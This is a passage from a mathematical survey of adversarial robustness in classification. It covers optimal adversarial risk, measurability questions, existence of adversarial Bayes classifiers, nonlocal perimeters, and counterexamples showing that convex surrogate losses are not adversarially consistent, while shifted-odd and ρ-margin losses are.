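Two classes show no such difference because a single number, the probability h(x) of label +1, describes a randomised classifier at each point x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers +1 wherever h(x) > t. Let t be drawn uniformly. At a +1 point where the lowest value of h in the surrounding ball is q, the deterministic classifier withstands the attack whenever t < q, which happens with probability q. At a -1 point where the highest value of h in the ball is s, it withstands the attack with probability 1-s. These probabilities equal the randomised classifier's accuracies under attack, so the deterministic classifiers have the same adversarial risk on average,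 and at least one of them does no worse than the randomised classifier. A single threshold does not work for three classes.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, explain the difference through the geometry of the constraints. For a bipartite graph, every corner of the region defined by the inequalities q_u + q_v ≤ 1 has only 0s and 1s as coordinates. A linear objective always reaches its optimum at a corner, and these corners correspond to deterministic classifiers. The conflict graph of Example C is a triangle, which is not bipartite, and its region has an additional corner at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

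For any number of classes, Dai and colleagues replace the graph with a conflict hypergraph, in which an edge may contain more than two points. A set of points forms an edge if they all have different labels and all their balls share a place. The best accuracy of a randomised classifier is then the solution of a linear program:

maximise Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over every edge.

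If the three classes of Example C have unequal masses, the best accuracy at ε = 0.55 is the largest of the three masses or 1/2, whichever is greater, so randomising helps only if every class has less than half the mass. When all three balls meet, the best accuracy is the largest mass. (The paper presents these two formulas as losses, but its own linear program shows that they are accuracies.) Finding the best deterministic classifier is harder because it requires finding the heaviest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. This problem is NP-hard in general graphs but tractable for two classes.

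Dai and colleagues found that overlaps of three or more balls had little effect at small attack radii in the image data they examined. For all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, they found about 3 million sets of three conflicting images and 10 million sets of four, yet adding these constraints did not change the lower bound from pairs alone. An upper bound on the best deterministic error was also close to the lower bound at small radii, so randomised classifiers could do only slightly better than deterministic ones. In the three-class problems, overlaps of three balls began to matter only when the optimal loss exceeded about 0.4.

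The difference between the optimum and trained networks was much larger. On 1,000 images from each of three CIFAR-10 classes, a network trained with TRADES, a widely used adversarial training method, had a loss of about 0.6 at a radius where the optimum was close to zero. Dai and colleagues suggest that possible causes are the limited class of functions the network can represent and the difficulty of the optimisation. The minimizability gap cannot be the cause, because it is also close to zero at that radius for the 0-1 loss.

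*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the multiclass theory from the 0-1 loss to a broad family of convex losses. It shows that the lowest adversarial risk equals the value of a second optimisation problem, which is convex and finite-dimensional whenever the data are finite. With cross-entropy and a fixed attack radius, that problem reduces to minimising -Σ p_v ln q_v under the constraints of the conflict hypergraph. In Example C, the solution is q = 1/2 at each corner for ε = 0.55 and q = 1/3 once all three balls meet, so the lowest cross-entropy rises from ln 2 (about 0.693) to ln 3 (about 1.099).

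These bounds are stronger than those from the 0-1 theory for the same loss. Because -ln q is never less than 1-q, the optimal randomised 0-1 error is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy, but in Example C at ε = 0.55 it is only 0.5. Comparing a network's training loss with 0.5 would overestimate how much the network could improve.

The paper also describes the problem from the attacker's side. For the 0-1 loss, the attacker moves each class's mass within the permitted distance to make the classes overlap as much as possible. The best accuracy is the total mass of the smallest measure that lies above all the attacked class distributions. At ε = 0.55, the attacker in Example C can send half of each corner's mass to each of its two overlaps. Each overlap holds 1/6 from each of two classes, so the measure must have mass 1/6 at each of the three overlaps, or 1/2 in total. For cross-entropy,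 a penalty based on relative entropy replaces the requirement that the measure lie above every class.

The results cover attacks with a fixed radius and attacks whose penalty grows with distance. With a fixed radius ε, the best classifier may not be unique even for cross-entropy, which is strictly convex, because the classifier's values at points more than ε from all the data don't affect the risk.

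## A classifier that is wrong only on a set of measure zero

Example D has a perfect classifier, unlike Examples A to C, where every classifier was wrong somewhere under attack. But some classifiers with the same ordinary risk do very badly under attack. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and every label is +1. The constant function f = 1 is always right, with or without an attack.

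Let g equal -1 at 0.5 and 1 everywhere else. An input falls exactly on 0.5 with probability zero, so the ordinary error of g is 0. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.6 onto 0.5, so the adversarial error is 0.2.

Let h equal -1 at every rational number and 1 at every irrational number. The rationals are countable, so they also have probability zero, and the ordinary error of h is 0. But every interval contains a rational number, so for every ε above 0 the attacker can turn every input into an error, and the adversarial error of h is 1.

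The surrogate risks behave the same way. The hinge loss of g under attack is 2 for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, which gives a risk of 0.4. Lowering g(0.5) from -1 to -99 raises the risk to 20. Changing a function at one point, where data almost never fall, can therefore make the adversarial surrogate risk arbitrarily large.

### Functions that agree almost everywhere

The functions f, g and h have adversarial errors of 0, 0.2 and 1, even though they agree almost everywhere, that is, except on a set of probability zero. Such functions are interchangeable in the classical argument. Example A also depended on such a set, the point 0.5. All of its data are at 0 and 1, but the classifier's value at 0.5 determines which of those two points it gets wrong.

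The distribution determines the label probability η only up to a set of probability zero. In Example D, the same distribution is described by η = 1 everywhere and by η = 1 everywhere except at 0.5, where η = 0. The classical rule, which assigns +1 where η > 1/2, gives the decisions of f in one case and those of g in the other. So even for a known distribution, the rule does not determine a unique adversarial error.

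A sequence of classifiers can also converge at every input without its adversarial error converging to that of the limit. Let fₙ equal -1 strictly between 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/n, and 1 elsewhere. Each input lies in that interval for only finitely many n, so fₙ(x) tends to 1 at every x, and the ordinary error 1/n tends to 0. The attacker can reach the interval from anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 + 1/n, so for n ≥ 3 the adversarial error is 0.2 + 1/n. This tends to 0.2, although the limit function has adversarial error 0.

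When classifiers converge at every point, the adversarial error of the limit is still at most the limit of the adversarial errors, because if the limit gives a wrong answer at some point in a ball, all but finitely many of the classifiers give the same wrong answer at that point. The inequality can fail if they converge only almost everywhere. For example, the sequence f, f, f, ... converges almost everywhere to g, which has a higher adversarial error than f.

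A neural network usually computes a continuous function, so it cannot be wrong at only one point of Example D. But it can be wrong on an interval of width 0.001 around 0.5, which gives it an ordinary error of 0.001 and an adversarial error of 0.201.

In the classical setting, changing a function on a set of probability zero does not affect its risk. Under attack, the same is true of the worst-case loss S_ε(φ(f)), the supremum of the loss over each ball, because it enters the risk through an integral. It is not always true of f itself, since changing f at a single point of probability zero may alter the worst-case loss throughout a ball. Frank and Niles-Weed use a single point in this way to show that a large class of losses fails under attack.

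### Is the adversarial risk well defined?

Let A be the set where a classifier answers +1, Aᶜ its complement, and A^ε the expansion of A, which is the union of the closed balls of radius ε around its points. An attacker can turn an input with label -1 into an error exactly when the input lies in A^ε. The adversarial risk is therefore

R^ε(A) = P₀(A^ε) + P₁((Aᶜ)^ε).

This formula requires the expansions to have probabilities. Probabilities are usually defined on Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The expansion of A is a union of balls, one for each point of A. This union is usually uncountable, so the expansion need not be Borel even if A is. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that for every ε > 0 some Borel set has an expansion that is not Borel. In the notation of surrogate risks, S_ε(g) need not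 be a Borel function even if g is.

On a line this cannot happen, because any union of intervals of positive length is Borel. It can happen in three dimensions. Suppose the attacker may move the first two coordinates by a Euclidean distance of at most ε and the third coordinate by at most ε, so the balls are cylinders. Some Borel sets in the plane have a projection onto an axis that is not Borel. Let G be such a set of pairs (s, t), with t always between -ε and ε, and let E be its non-Borel projection onto the s-axis. Let A be the set of points (s, ε, t) with (s, t) in G.

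To get from (u, 0, 0) to a point of A, the attacker must raise the second coordinate to ε. This uses up all the movement allowed in the first two coordinates, so the first stays at u, while the third can take any value from -ε to ε. So (u, 0, 0) lies in A^ε exactly when u lies in E. If A^ε were Borel, its intersection with the line of points (u, 0, 0) would also be Borel, and so would E.

The standard solution is to use a larger family of sets, the universally measurable sets. A set is universally measurable if, for every finite Borel measure, it differs from some Borel set only within a set of measure zero, so every data distribution assigns it a probability. Pydi and Jog show that the expansion of a Borel set is always universally measurable, and Meunier and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the adversarial surrogate loss of any Borel function. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021),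 in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, need a stronger property because their proofs expand and shrink sets several times in a row. They show that in ordinary d-dimensional space, the expansion of a universally measurable set is also universally measurable.

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) avoids the problem by using open balls, which exclude points at distance exactly ε. A union of open balls is open and therefore Borel. Using open balls changes some borderline cases. In Example A at ε = 0.5, the open balls do not meet, so the lowest adversarial error is 0 instead of 1/2. If both classes have densities, however, Pydi and Jog's results imply that every classifier has the same adversarial error with open balls as with closed ones.

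### Does a best classifier exist?

In the ordinary setting, η gives a minimiser directly, one input at a time. Under attack, no such formula is available, and classifiers might approach the infimum of the adversarial risk without reaching it, just as 1/x² approaches zero as x grows. An adversarial Bayes classifier, one that attains this infimum, therefore needs a separate existence proof.

Awasthi and colleagues start from a sequence of sets A₁, A₂, ... whose adversarial risk tends to the infimum, and they look for a limit. A sequence of sets may have no convergent subsequence. For example, if Aₙ is the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1, the sets are stripes that get finer as n grows, and no subsequence converges almost everywhere. The expansions of these sets do converge, because once the gaps between the stripes are no wider than ε, the expansion of Aₙ covers the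 whole interval. Awasthi and colleagues prove that any sequence of sets has a subsequence whose expansions converge outside a set of volume zero.

Take such a subsequence, and let A be the set of points that belong to infinitely many of its members. Awasthi and colleagues show that A is optimal by comparing the errors for each label:

- If an input with label -1 lies in A^ε, its ball contains a point that belongs to infinitely many of the sets, so the input lies in infinitely many of the expansions. Where the expansions converge, it lies in all but finitely many of them, so the attack on it also succeeds against nearly all the sets.
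- If an attacker can move an input with label +1 out of A, the destination belongs to only finitely many of the sets. The attack therefore succeeds against all the later ones, whether or not the expansions converge.

The adversarial risk of A is thus at most the infimum. The argument for label -1 leaves out a set of volume zero, which has probability zero under P₀ if P₀ has a density. If only P₁ has one, a similar argument works with the labels exchanged. The theorem therefore covers closed balls in any norm if at least one class has a density. Awasthi and colleagues added the density assumption in the extended version, where they also corrected an error about the measurability of expansions in general metric spaces.

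They also prove that certain changes to a classifier never raise its adversarial risk. One such change switches the answer from -1 to +1 at every point for which each closed ball of radius ε containing the point also contains a point with the answer +1. Under attack, a classifier is right about an input with label -1 only if it answers -1 on the whole ball around that input, and the change does not alter any answer in such a ball. In Example D, the change turns both g and h into a classifier that always answers +1. It can also affect sets of positive probability. For example, on a line, it removes any isolated interval of -1 answers shorter than 2ε.

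Pydi and Jog obtain existence from the theory of robust hypothesis testing, which Huber and Strassen developed in 1973 for set functions that need not be additive. If v(A) is the probability of the expansion A^ε, then

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

For an ordinary probability the two sides are equal. Pydi and Jog show that the inequality and some continuity properties are enough for Huber and Strassen's theory to apply, which gives them an optimal classifier and an optimal attack. Frank and Niles-Weed describe the theorem as assuming densities, though it does not explicitly require them. This reading makes sense because the theorem allows A to be any Lebesgue measurable set, and the adversarial risk of such a set may be undefined if the classes have no densities. Frank and Niles-Weed prove a version for d-dimensional space without this assumption and show that the optimal classifier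 can be a Borel function.

Pydi and Jog also consider more general spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. For these spaces, they guarantee only that there are classifiers whose adversarial risk is as close to the lowest value as desired.

### Ordinary error plus a perimeter

An input that a classifier gets wrong without an attack is also wrong under attack, since the attacker may leave it where it is. The attack adds only the correctly classified inputs from which the attacker can reach the other answer:

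R^ε(A) = R(A) + P₀(A^ε \ A) + P₁((Aᶜ)^ε \ Aᶜ).

Here A^ε \ A is the part of the expansion outside A. The identity holds exactly for every classifier and every distribution. In Example D, R(A) is 0 for f, g and h, and the added mass is 0, 0.2 and 1 respectively.

Bungert and colleagues divide the added mass by ε and call the result a nonlocal perimeter, Per_ε(A), so that

R^ε(A) = R(A) + ε Per_ε(A).

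To see why this is a kind of perimeter, let A be a disc of radius r greater than ε. Suppose inputs with label +1 fill the disc and inputs with label -1 surround it, both with density 1. The attacker can cause errors in a strip of width ε on each side of the edge. The outer strip has area 2πrε + πε² and the inner strip has area 2πrε - πε². Their sum divided by ε is 4πr, twice the circumference. The perimeter is called nonlocal because it depends on the data throughout the two strips as well as on the edge.

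The usual perimeter in geometric measure theory ignores sets of volume zero, so it is zero for the sets where g and h are wrong. The nonlocal perimeter is 2 for g and 1/ε for h. At density 1, an isolated wrong point adds 2ε to the error on a line but πε² in a plane, so for small ε, single points matter less in higher dimensions. A dense set of wrong points still makes every input an error.

In this formulation, minimising the adversarial risk means trading ordinary error against the length of the boundary. Bungert and colleagues prove that in Euclidean space at least one optimal classifier has a boundary that is locally the graph of a differentiable function. They also show that the adversarial risk satisfies the same inequality for unions and intersections as v above. If A and B both attain the lowest risk m, then the risks of A ∪ B and A ∩ B sum to at most 2m. Neither can be below m, so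 both are optimal too. Many classifiers may therefore be optimal. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) connects the success of convex losses to a form of uniqueness.

### Replacing the supremum by an essential supremum

Using an essential supremum can make sets of measure zero harmless again. For a reference measure ν, the essential supremum of a function over a ball is the smallest number that the function exceeds only on a subset of ν-measure zero. If ν is ordinary length, the attacker in Example D can no longer use the point 0.5 or the rational numbers, and f, g and h all have adversarial error 0.

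The lowest adversarial error depends on the choice of ν. If ν is the data distribution, the attacker can move points only to places where there are data. In Example A at ε = 0.6, the ball around each point contains no other data point, so neither point can move, and the lowest error drops from 1/2 to 0. Bungert and colleagues give a similar example with data at -1 and 1. If ν also includes ordinary length, the overlap between 0.4 and 0.6 has positive measure, and the lowest error is 1/2 again.

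Bungert and colleagues therefore require a reference measure with three properties:

- every set of ν-measure zero has probability zero under the data distribution;
- ν gives positive measure to every neighbourhood of every point less than ε from the data;
- at almost every point, doubling the radius of a very small ball multiplies its measure by at most a bounded factor.

In d-dimensional space, if the data are finite or have a density, we can take ν to be the sum of the data distribution and a Gaussian distribution. Any classifier A then has a version A* that differs from it only on a set of ν-measure zero and for which the supremum and the essential supremum agree around every data point. To construct A*, we find the data points for which A outputs +1 on the surrounding ball except on a set of ν-measure zero, and change the output to +1 on the whole ball. We do the same for -1 and leave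 the output unchanged at all other points. In Example D, this replaces g with a classifier that outputs +1 on all inputs.

The construction requires open balls. If an open ball that is +1 almost everywhere met one that is -1 almost everywhere, their intersection would contain a small ball of positive measure, and almost every point in it would have to be both +1 and -1, which is impossible. Closed balls can meet at a single point, as in Example A at ε = 0.5, and the construction would then assign both values to that point.

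Bungert and colleagues use the essential supremum as an intermediate step in proving that a minimiser exists. They minimise the modified risk over functions with values between 0 and 1, a larger set in which every minimising sequence has a subsequence that converges in a weak, averaged sense. Thresholding the limit at almost any level gives an optimal classifier for the modified risk, for much the same reason that a randomised classifier for two classes does no better than its deterministic thresholds. Replacing this classifier with its version A* gives a minimiser of the original adversarial risk. The proof works in general metric spaces and covers finite data sets, which the density assumption of Awasthi and colleagues excludes.

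### When the attack radius is small

As ε shrinks, the perimeter term contributes less to the adversarial risk, but it can still determine which classifier is optimal among those with the same ordinary error. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under suitable conditions, the optimal classifiers approach an ordinary Bayes classifier with the smallest density-weighted perimeter.

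Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, determine how quickly this happens when the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique up to sets of measure zero. They assume continuous class densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, and use open balls in any norm. Within any bounded region, the Hausdorff distance between the +1 sets of the Bayes classifier and any adversarial Bayes classifier is at most a constant times √ε. This distance is large if either set contains a point far from the other. If the Bayes boundary is smooth enough, the bound improves to a constant times ε.

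No such bound could hold for every minimiser of the ordinary risk, because changing a classifier's output from -1 to +1 at a single point far from the boundary does not change that risk. The change does raise the adversarial risk, because an attacker can move any nearby, correctly classified -1 input to that point.

A rough calculation from the split above explains the two rates. Suppose the Bayes boundary in a plane has a corner, and a classifier cuts the corner off at depth t. This changes the prediction on an area of order t², where the class densities differ by order t, so the ordinary error rises by about t³. The cut also shortens the boundary by order t, which lowers the perimeter term by about εt. Cutting deeper reduces the sum of the two terms until t³ is about εt, so the best t is about √ε. On a smooth curve, a cut of the same depth shortens the boundary less, and the best boundary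 moves only by about ε.

Morris and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version. In d dimensions, it requires at most about ε^(-3d) samples, ignoring constants. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, this bound is 10³⁰.

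## Two classes with the same distribution inside one ball

In Example A, the two points needed different values of f where their balls overlapped, so no function could reach the pointwise minima and Step 2 failed. In Example E, a single function does reach the pointwise minimum at every input, and it minimises both adversarial risks. The classical argument still fails for the logistic and hinge losses, because a sequence of functions can approach the lowest surrogate risk while every function in it misclassifies all inputs under attack. Meunier and colleagues found this counterexample for a single input, and Frank and Niles-Weed adapted it to the form below.

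### Example E: small values of both signs

Each label has probability 1/2, and both classes are uniformly distributed on the closed ball of radius R around the origin. The label probability η is therefore 1/2 everywhere. The attack radius ε = 2R equals the diameter of the ball, so an attacker can move any input to any other point of the ball.

Without an attack, every function has an error of at least 1/2 and a surrogate risk of at least C*_φ(1/2), and an attack cannot lower either. The function f = 0 assigns the label -1 everywhere, so its adversarial error is 1/2. Its surrogate loss is φ(0) under both labels. For the logistic and hinge losses, φ(0) equals C*_φ(1/2), so f = 0 minimises both the adversarial error and the adversarial surrogate risk. The minimizability gap is zero for both.

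Now let fₙ equal 1/n at the centre of the ball and -1/n everywhere else. If an input has label +1, the attacker moves it to a point other than the centre, where fₙ is -1/n. If it has label -1, the attacker moves it to the centre, where fₙ is 1/n. In both cases the prediction is wrong and the loss is φ(-1/n). Hence

R^ε_φ(fₙ) = φ(-1/n) and R^ε(fₙ) = 1.

Because φ is continuous, φ(-1/n) tends to φ(0), the lowest possible surrogate risk. The functions fₙ are therefore a minimising sequence for the adversarial surrogate risk, but their adversarial error stays at 1, twice the optimum.

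| Function | Logistic risk under attack | Hinge risk under attack | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁₀ | 0.744 | 1.100 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀ | 0.698 | 1.010 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀₀ | 0.694 | 1.001 | 1 |
| f = 0 (optimal) | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.5 |

Other minimising sequences, such as the constants 1/n, cause no trouble, since their adversarial error is 1/2 for every n. But comparing surrogate risks does not reliably pick out such functions. The constant function 0.1 has a logistic risk of about 0.6944 and f₁₀₀₀ has about 0.6936, so a learner that compared the two by surrogate risk would choose f₁₀₀₀, which has twice the adversarial error.

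### Why Step 5 fails

In Example E, every exact minimiser of the adversarial surrogate risk also minimises the adversarial risk. Let m and M be the infimum and supremum of f over the ball around an input. The surrogate loss at that input, averaged over the two labels, is ½φ(m) + ½φ(-M). For the logistic loss, this reaches its minimum, φ(0), only if m and M are both zero, so a minimiser must be zero throughout the balls around the inputs. For the hinge loss, it equals 1 + ½(M - m) when m and M lie between -1 and 1, so the minimisers are the constants in that range. Any constant gives all inputs the same label, so its adversarial error is 1/2, which is the minimum.

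Studying only the minimisers would therefore reveal no problem with either loss. In ordinary classification, this would be enough to show that both losses are consistent, because consistency is equivalent to a condition on minimisers (Step 5). Frank and Niles-Weed conclude from the counterexample that this equivalence does not hold in the adversarial setting.

The problem appears in their direct proof of the ordinary equivalence. If a sequence of predictions α₁, α₂, ... at a single input has conditional risk tending to C*_φ(η), some subsequence converges to a minimiser a, which may be infinite. If a is not zero, the predictions in the subsequence eventually have the same sign as a, so they give the same label as the minimiser. If a is zero, the predictions may keep changing sign, and the proof needs another argument.

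That argument uses the consistency of φ. If zero minimises C_φ(η, ·), then -1, the label assigned to a score of zero, must be optimal, so η ≤ 1/2. Swapping the labels turns C_φ(η, α) into C_φ(1-η, -α), so zero also minimises C_φ(1-η, ·), which gives 1-η ≤ 1/2. Hence η = 1/2. Both labels are then equally good, so a sequence can keep changing sign without increasing the classification risk.

Under attack, the sign of f matters even when η = 1/2. A function that keeps one sign throughout the ball around an input is wrong for one label, so its error at that input is 1/2. A function that takes both signs in the ball is wrong for both labels, so its error is 1. Since |fₙ| ≤ 1/n, fₙ converges uniformly to zero as n grows. The surrogate loss barely changes when f changes by 1/n, but the 0-1 error depends on the sign of f, however small f is.

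The single point at the centre makes the calculation short, but the failure does not depend on it. Suppose the inputs lie on a line between -R and R, and let f(x) = δx for a small δ > 0. The ball around x reaches from x - 2R to x + 2R, so it always contains points where f is negative and points where f is positive. The adversarial error is therefore 1 for every δ. The hinge loss at x, averaged over the labels, is

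½(1 - δ(x - 2R)) + ½(1 + δ(x + 2R)) = 1 + 2Rδ,

which tends to the optimum 1 as δ tends to 0. These functions are continuous, even linear, and they take each sign on a set of positive length in every ball. Replacing the supremum by an essential supremum, which made the isolated point of Example D harmless, would not help here.

### Every convex loss fails

The derivation used only one property of the loss, that C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0). Every convex loss has this property because, as noted in Step 3, the average of φ(α) and φ(-α) is at least φ(0), with equality at α = 0.

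So no convex loss is adversarially consistent. This holds for every attack radius ε > 0, since one can choose R = ε/2. By contrast, all four convex losses in the Step 3 table are consistent in ordinary classification.

Awasthi and colleagues, in their paper on calibration, found that the worst-case versions of convex losses are not calibrated for several restricted classes of functions, including generalised linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer. They counted f(x) = 0 as an error under both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that under this convention, convex losses fail even without an attack. At a single input with η = 1/2, predicting zero minimises any convex surrogate, but the convention gives it an error of 1 instead of 1/2. Example E avoids this objection because fₙ is never zero, and the error of fₙ under attack is 1 under either convention.

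### Dropping convexity is not enough

The sigmoid loss φ(α) = 1/(1+e^α) is not convex, but it fails on the same example. Since φ(α) + φ(-α) = 1 for every α, their average is always 1/2, which is φ(0). The surrogate risk of fₙ is about 0.525 at n = 10 and 0.502 at n = 100, and tends to the optimum 0.5 as n grows.

Meunier and colleagues extend this to every loss of the form λ + ψ(α), where λ is a constant and ψ is an odd function, meaning that ψ(-α) = -ψ(α). When both labels are equally likely, the two values of ψ cancel, so the average loss is λ for every prediction, including zero.

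A shift to the right removes the indifference. Meunier and colleagues define a *shifted odd loss* as

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α - τ), with τ > 0,

where ψ is odd, continuous, non-increasing, strictly decreasing near zero and never below -λ. The *shifted sigmoid loss* is one example:

φ(α) = 1/(1+e^(α-τ)).

With τ = 1 and η = 1/2, the constant prediction α = 0 has an average loss of φ(0), about 0.731. The average loss falls as α moves away from zero. It is about 0.690 at α = 1, 0.611 at α = 2 and 0.508 at α = 5, and it approaches 0.5 as α tends to +∞ or −∞. Zero is therefore the worst constant prediction for this loss, whereas it is one of the best for a convex loss.

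The *ρ-margin loss* has the same property and is easier to compute by hand. For ρ > 0, it is

φ(α) = min(1, max(0, 1 - α/ρ)).

The loss equals 1 for α ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at α = ρ and stays there. When η = 1/2, any prediction with |α| ≥ ρ has loss 0 under one label and 1 under the other, for an average of 1/2. A prediction of 0 has loss 1 under both labels.

The table gives the surrogate risk of fₙ in Example E for the three non-convex losses.

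| Loss | n = 10 | n = 100 | Limit φ(0) | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, τ = 0 | 0.525 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| ρ-margin, any ρ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

For the last two losses, fₙ is no longer a minimising sequence, and changing its values does not make it one. Any function that is positive somewhere in a ball and zero or negative somewhere else in it has a worst-case loss of at least φ(0) under each label. In Example E, a function that does this in every ball therefore has a surrogate risk of at least φ(0), which is well above the optimum for both losses.

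φ(0) exceeds the lowest risk by an amount that depends on the shift τ. For the shifted sigmoid, this amount is ½tanh(τ/2), which is 0.231 at τ = 1 but only 0.025 at τ = 0.1. Any positive shift excludes the counterexample, but a small one leaves little difference in risk between good and bad functions.

These losses lack the computational advantage of convexity. The ρ-margin loss is also flat for α < 0, so an input misclassified by a clear margin contributes nothing to the gradient descent update.

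### When a loss is adversarially calibrated

The same sign changes can occur with only one input in the data. Put all the mass at a point x with η = 1/2, and let fₙ be -1/n at x and 1/n elsewhere. For any ε > 0, the ball around x contains both values, so the adversarial error is 1 and the surrogate risk is φ(-1/n). If φ(0) = C*_φ(1/2), the loss therefore fails the adversarial version of calibration, which is the requirement at a single input. Meunier and colleagues use this argument to prove a necessary condition, their Theorem 3.1:

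*If a continuous margin loss is adversarially calibrated, then it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, and α = 0 does not minimise ½φ(α) + ½φ(-α).*

The second requirement is that C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0). Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the two requirements are also sufficient if φ is non-increasing everywhere and strictly decreasing near zero.

To see why they suffice, we consider how a function can have a higher adversarial error than necessary at one input:

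- If η > 1/2, it must be zero or negative at some point u of the ball. The surrogate loss is then at least C_φ(η, f(u)), and ordinary calibration keeps this a fixed distance above C*_φ(η).
- If η < 1/2, it must be positive somewhere in the ball, and the same argument applies with the labels exchanged.
- If η = 1/2, it must be positive at one point of the ball and zero or negative at another. The surrogate loss is then at least φ(0), which is a fixed distance above C*_φ(1/2) by the second requirement.

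Ordinary calibration thus constrains predictions at every label probability η except 1/2, because without an attack every prediction has the same error at η = 1/2. Meunier and colleagues describe inputs with η = 1/2 as those on which the Bayes classifier is undecided.

The argument holds even if φ is not strictly decreasing near zero. It therefore also covers the ρ-margin loss, which does not satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3.2 because it is flat to the left of zero.

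For the losses in this reference, which are non-increasing and tend to zero, the two requirements reduce to one. Frank and Niles-Weed show that C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0) implies ordinary consistency, and they note that this simple condition did not seem to be known. The function C*_φ is concave and symmetric around 1/2, so it is largest there. If its value at 1/2 is below φ(0), then all its values are, and the loss passes Frank's test for ordinary consistency. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the inequality suffices for adversarial consistency.

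For a convex loss, the guarantee weakens gradually as η approaches 1/2. The next table compares two mistakes at a single input. The first is predicting the less likely label without an attack. The second is having a score that takes both signs within the ball under attack. The last three columns give the lowest possible excess surrogate loss for the second mistake, φ(0) - C*_φ(η).

| η | Excess error, wrong label, no attack | Excess error, both signs, attack | Hinge | Logistic | ρ-margin |
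|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.193 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.60 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Without an attack, the excess error tends to zero as the excess hinge and logistic losses do, so a small excess surrogate loss guarantees a small excess error. Under attack, the excess hinge and logistic losses still tend to zero, but the excess error never falls below 1/2. At η = 0.51, a function can be within 0.001 of the lowest logistic loss at an input and still be wrong there for both labels. For the ρ-margin loss, the lowest excess loss equals the excess error in every row.

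### How special the example is

Frank calls the distribution in this counterexample "fairly atypical". It is unusual because both classes have the same distribution, so no classifier does better than a coin toss even without an attack, and because the attacker can move any input to any other.

The example also works when the attack cannot reach the whole ball from every input. Frank states it with a ball of radius ε instead of ε/2, which is enough because the attack can still move every input to the centre. A different sequence works for every ε > 0, however widely the data are spread. Let fₙ be 1/n at points whose coordinates are all rational and -1/n elsewhere, much like the function h in Example D. Every ball of positive radius contains points of both kinds, so if the two classes have the same distribution, the adversarial error is 1 and the surrogate risk is again φ(-1/n).

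An attack can make the two classes coincide even when they are separate in the data. In Example A, the label is certain at both points, +1 at 0 and -1 at 1, but at ε = 0.6 the attacker can move both to 0.5. Let fₙ be 1/n at 0.5 and -1/n elsewhere. The ball around 0 contains points where fₙ is negative, and the ball around 1 contains 0.5, where fₙ is positive. Under attack, fₙ therefore misclassifies both inputs, and its surrogate risk is φ(-1/n). For a convex loss, this risk tends to φ(0), the lowest adversarial surrogate risk in Example A, as n grows. The adversarial error of fₙ remains 1, although the lowest possible error is 1/2.

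*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* extends the construction to a much larger family of distributions with densities and identifies the distributions with densities outside that family for which convex losses remain consistent.

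## The ρ-margin loss and the proof through optimal attacks

The ρ-margin and shifted sigmoid losses exclude the bad sequences of Example E and are adversarially calibrated at each individual input. That alone does not make them adversarially consistent, because consistency must hold for every distribution, and in Example A the lowest risk over two inputs was far above the lowest risk at either input alone.

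In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed proved that both losses are consistent. They recover a pointwise analysis by replacing the original data distribution with the distribution after a well-chosen attack. On the attacked data, the lowest risk is again an average of conditional risks, each minimised separately.

### Attacks as transport plans

Until now the attacker has moved each input to the worst point in its ball for a given f. We now fix an attack that does not depend on f. It turns the class distributions P₁ and P₀ into new distributions P₁′ and P₀′, and we need to know which new distributions such an attack can produce.

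A transport plan from a distribution Q to a distribution Q′ is a joint distribution γ of pairs (x, x′) where x follows Q and x′ follows Q′. It specifies how much mass moves from one region to another. The W∞ distance between Q and Q′ is the smallest r for which some plan moves no mass farther than r. The W∞ ball of radius ε around Q contains every Q′ within W∞ distance ε of Q.

We can use a formula in Pydi and Jog to check whether Q′ lies in the ball without finding a plan. Q′ lies in the ball exactly when, for every region, the mass Q′ puts there is at most the mass Q puts within distance ε of it.

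Unlike a rule that sends each input to one destination, a plan can split the mass at a single point. Splitting matters when the attacker has to move before the classifier is chosen. Example B has labels +1, -1 and +1 at 0, 1 and 2, with masses 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and ε = 0.6. If the attacker sends all the mass at 1 to 0.5, only the 0.3 from 0 can also reach that point, and the best classifier is wrong on just 0.3. Sending it all to 1.5 gives the same result. But if the attacker sends half to each point, and moves the +1 mass from 0 to 0.5 and from 2 to 1.5, then 0.5 and 1.5 each hold 0.3 with label +1 and 0.2 with label -1. Every classifier is then wrong on at least 0.4, which is the lowest adversarial risk in Example B.

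### The average of a supremum

One inequality connects these attacks to the adversarial risk. For every function g and every Q′ in the W∞ ball of radius ε around Q,

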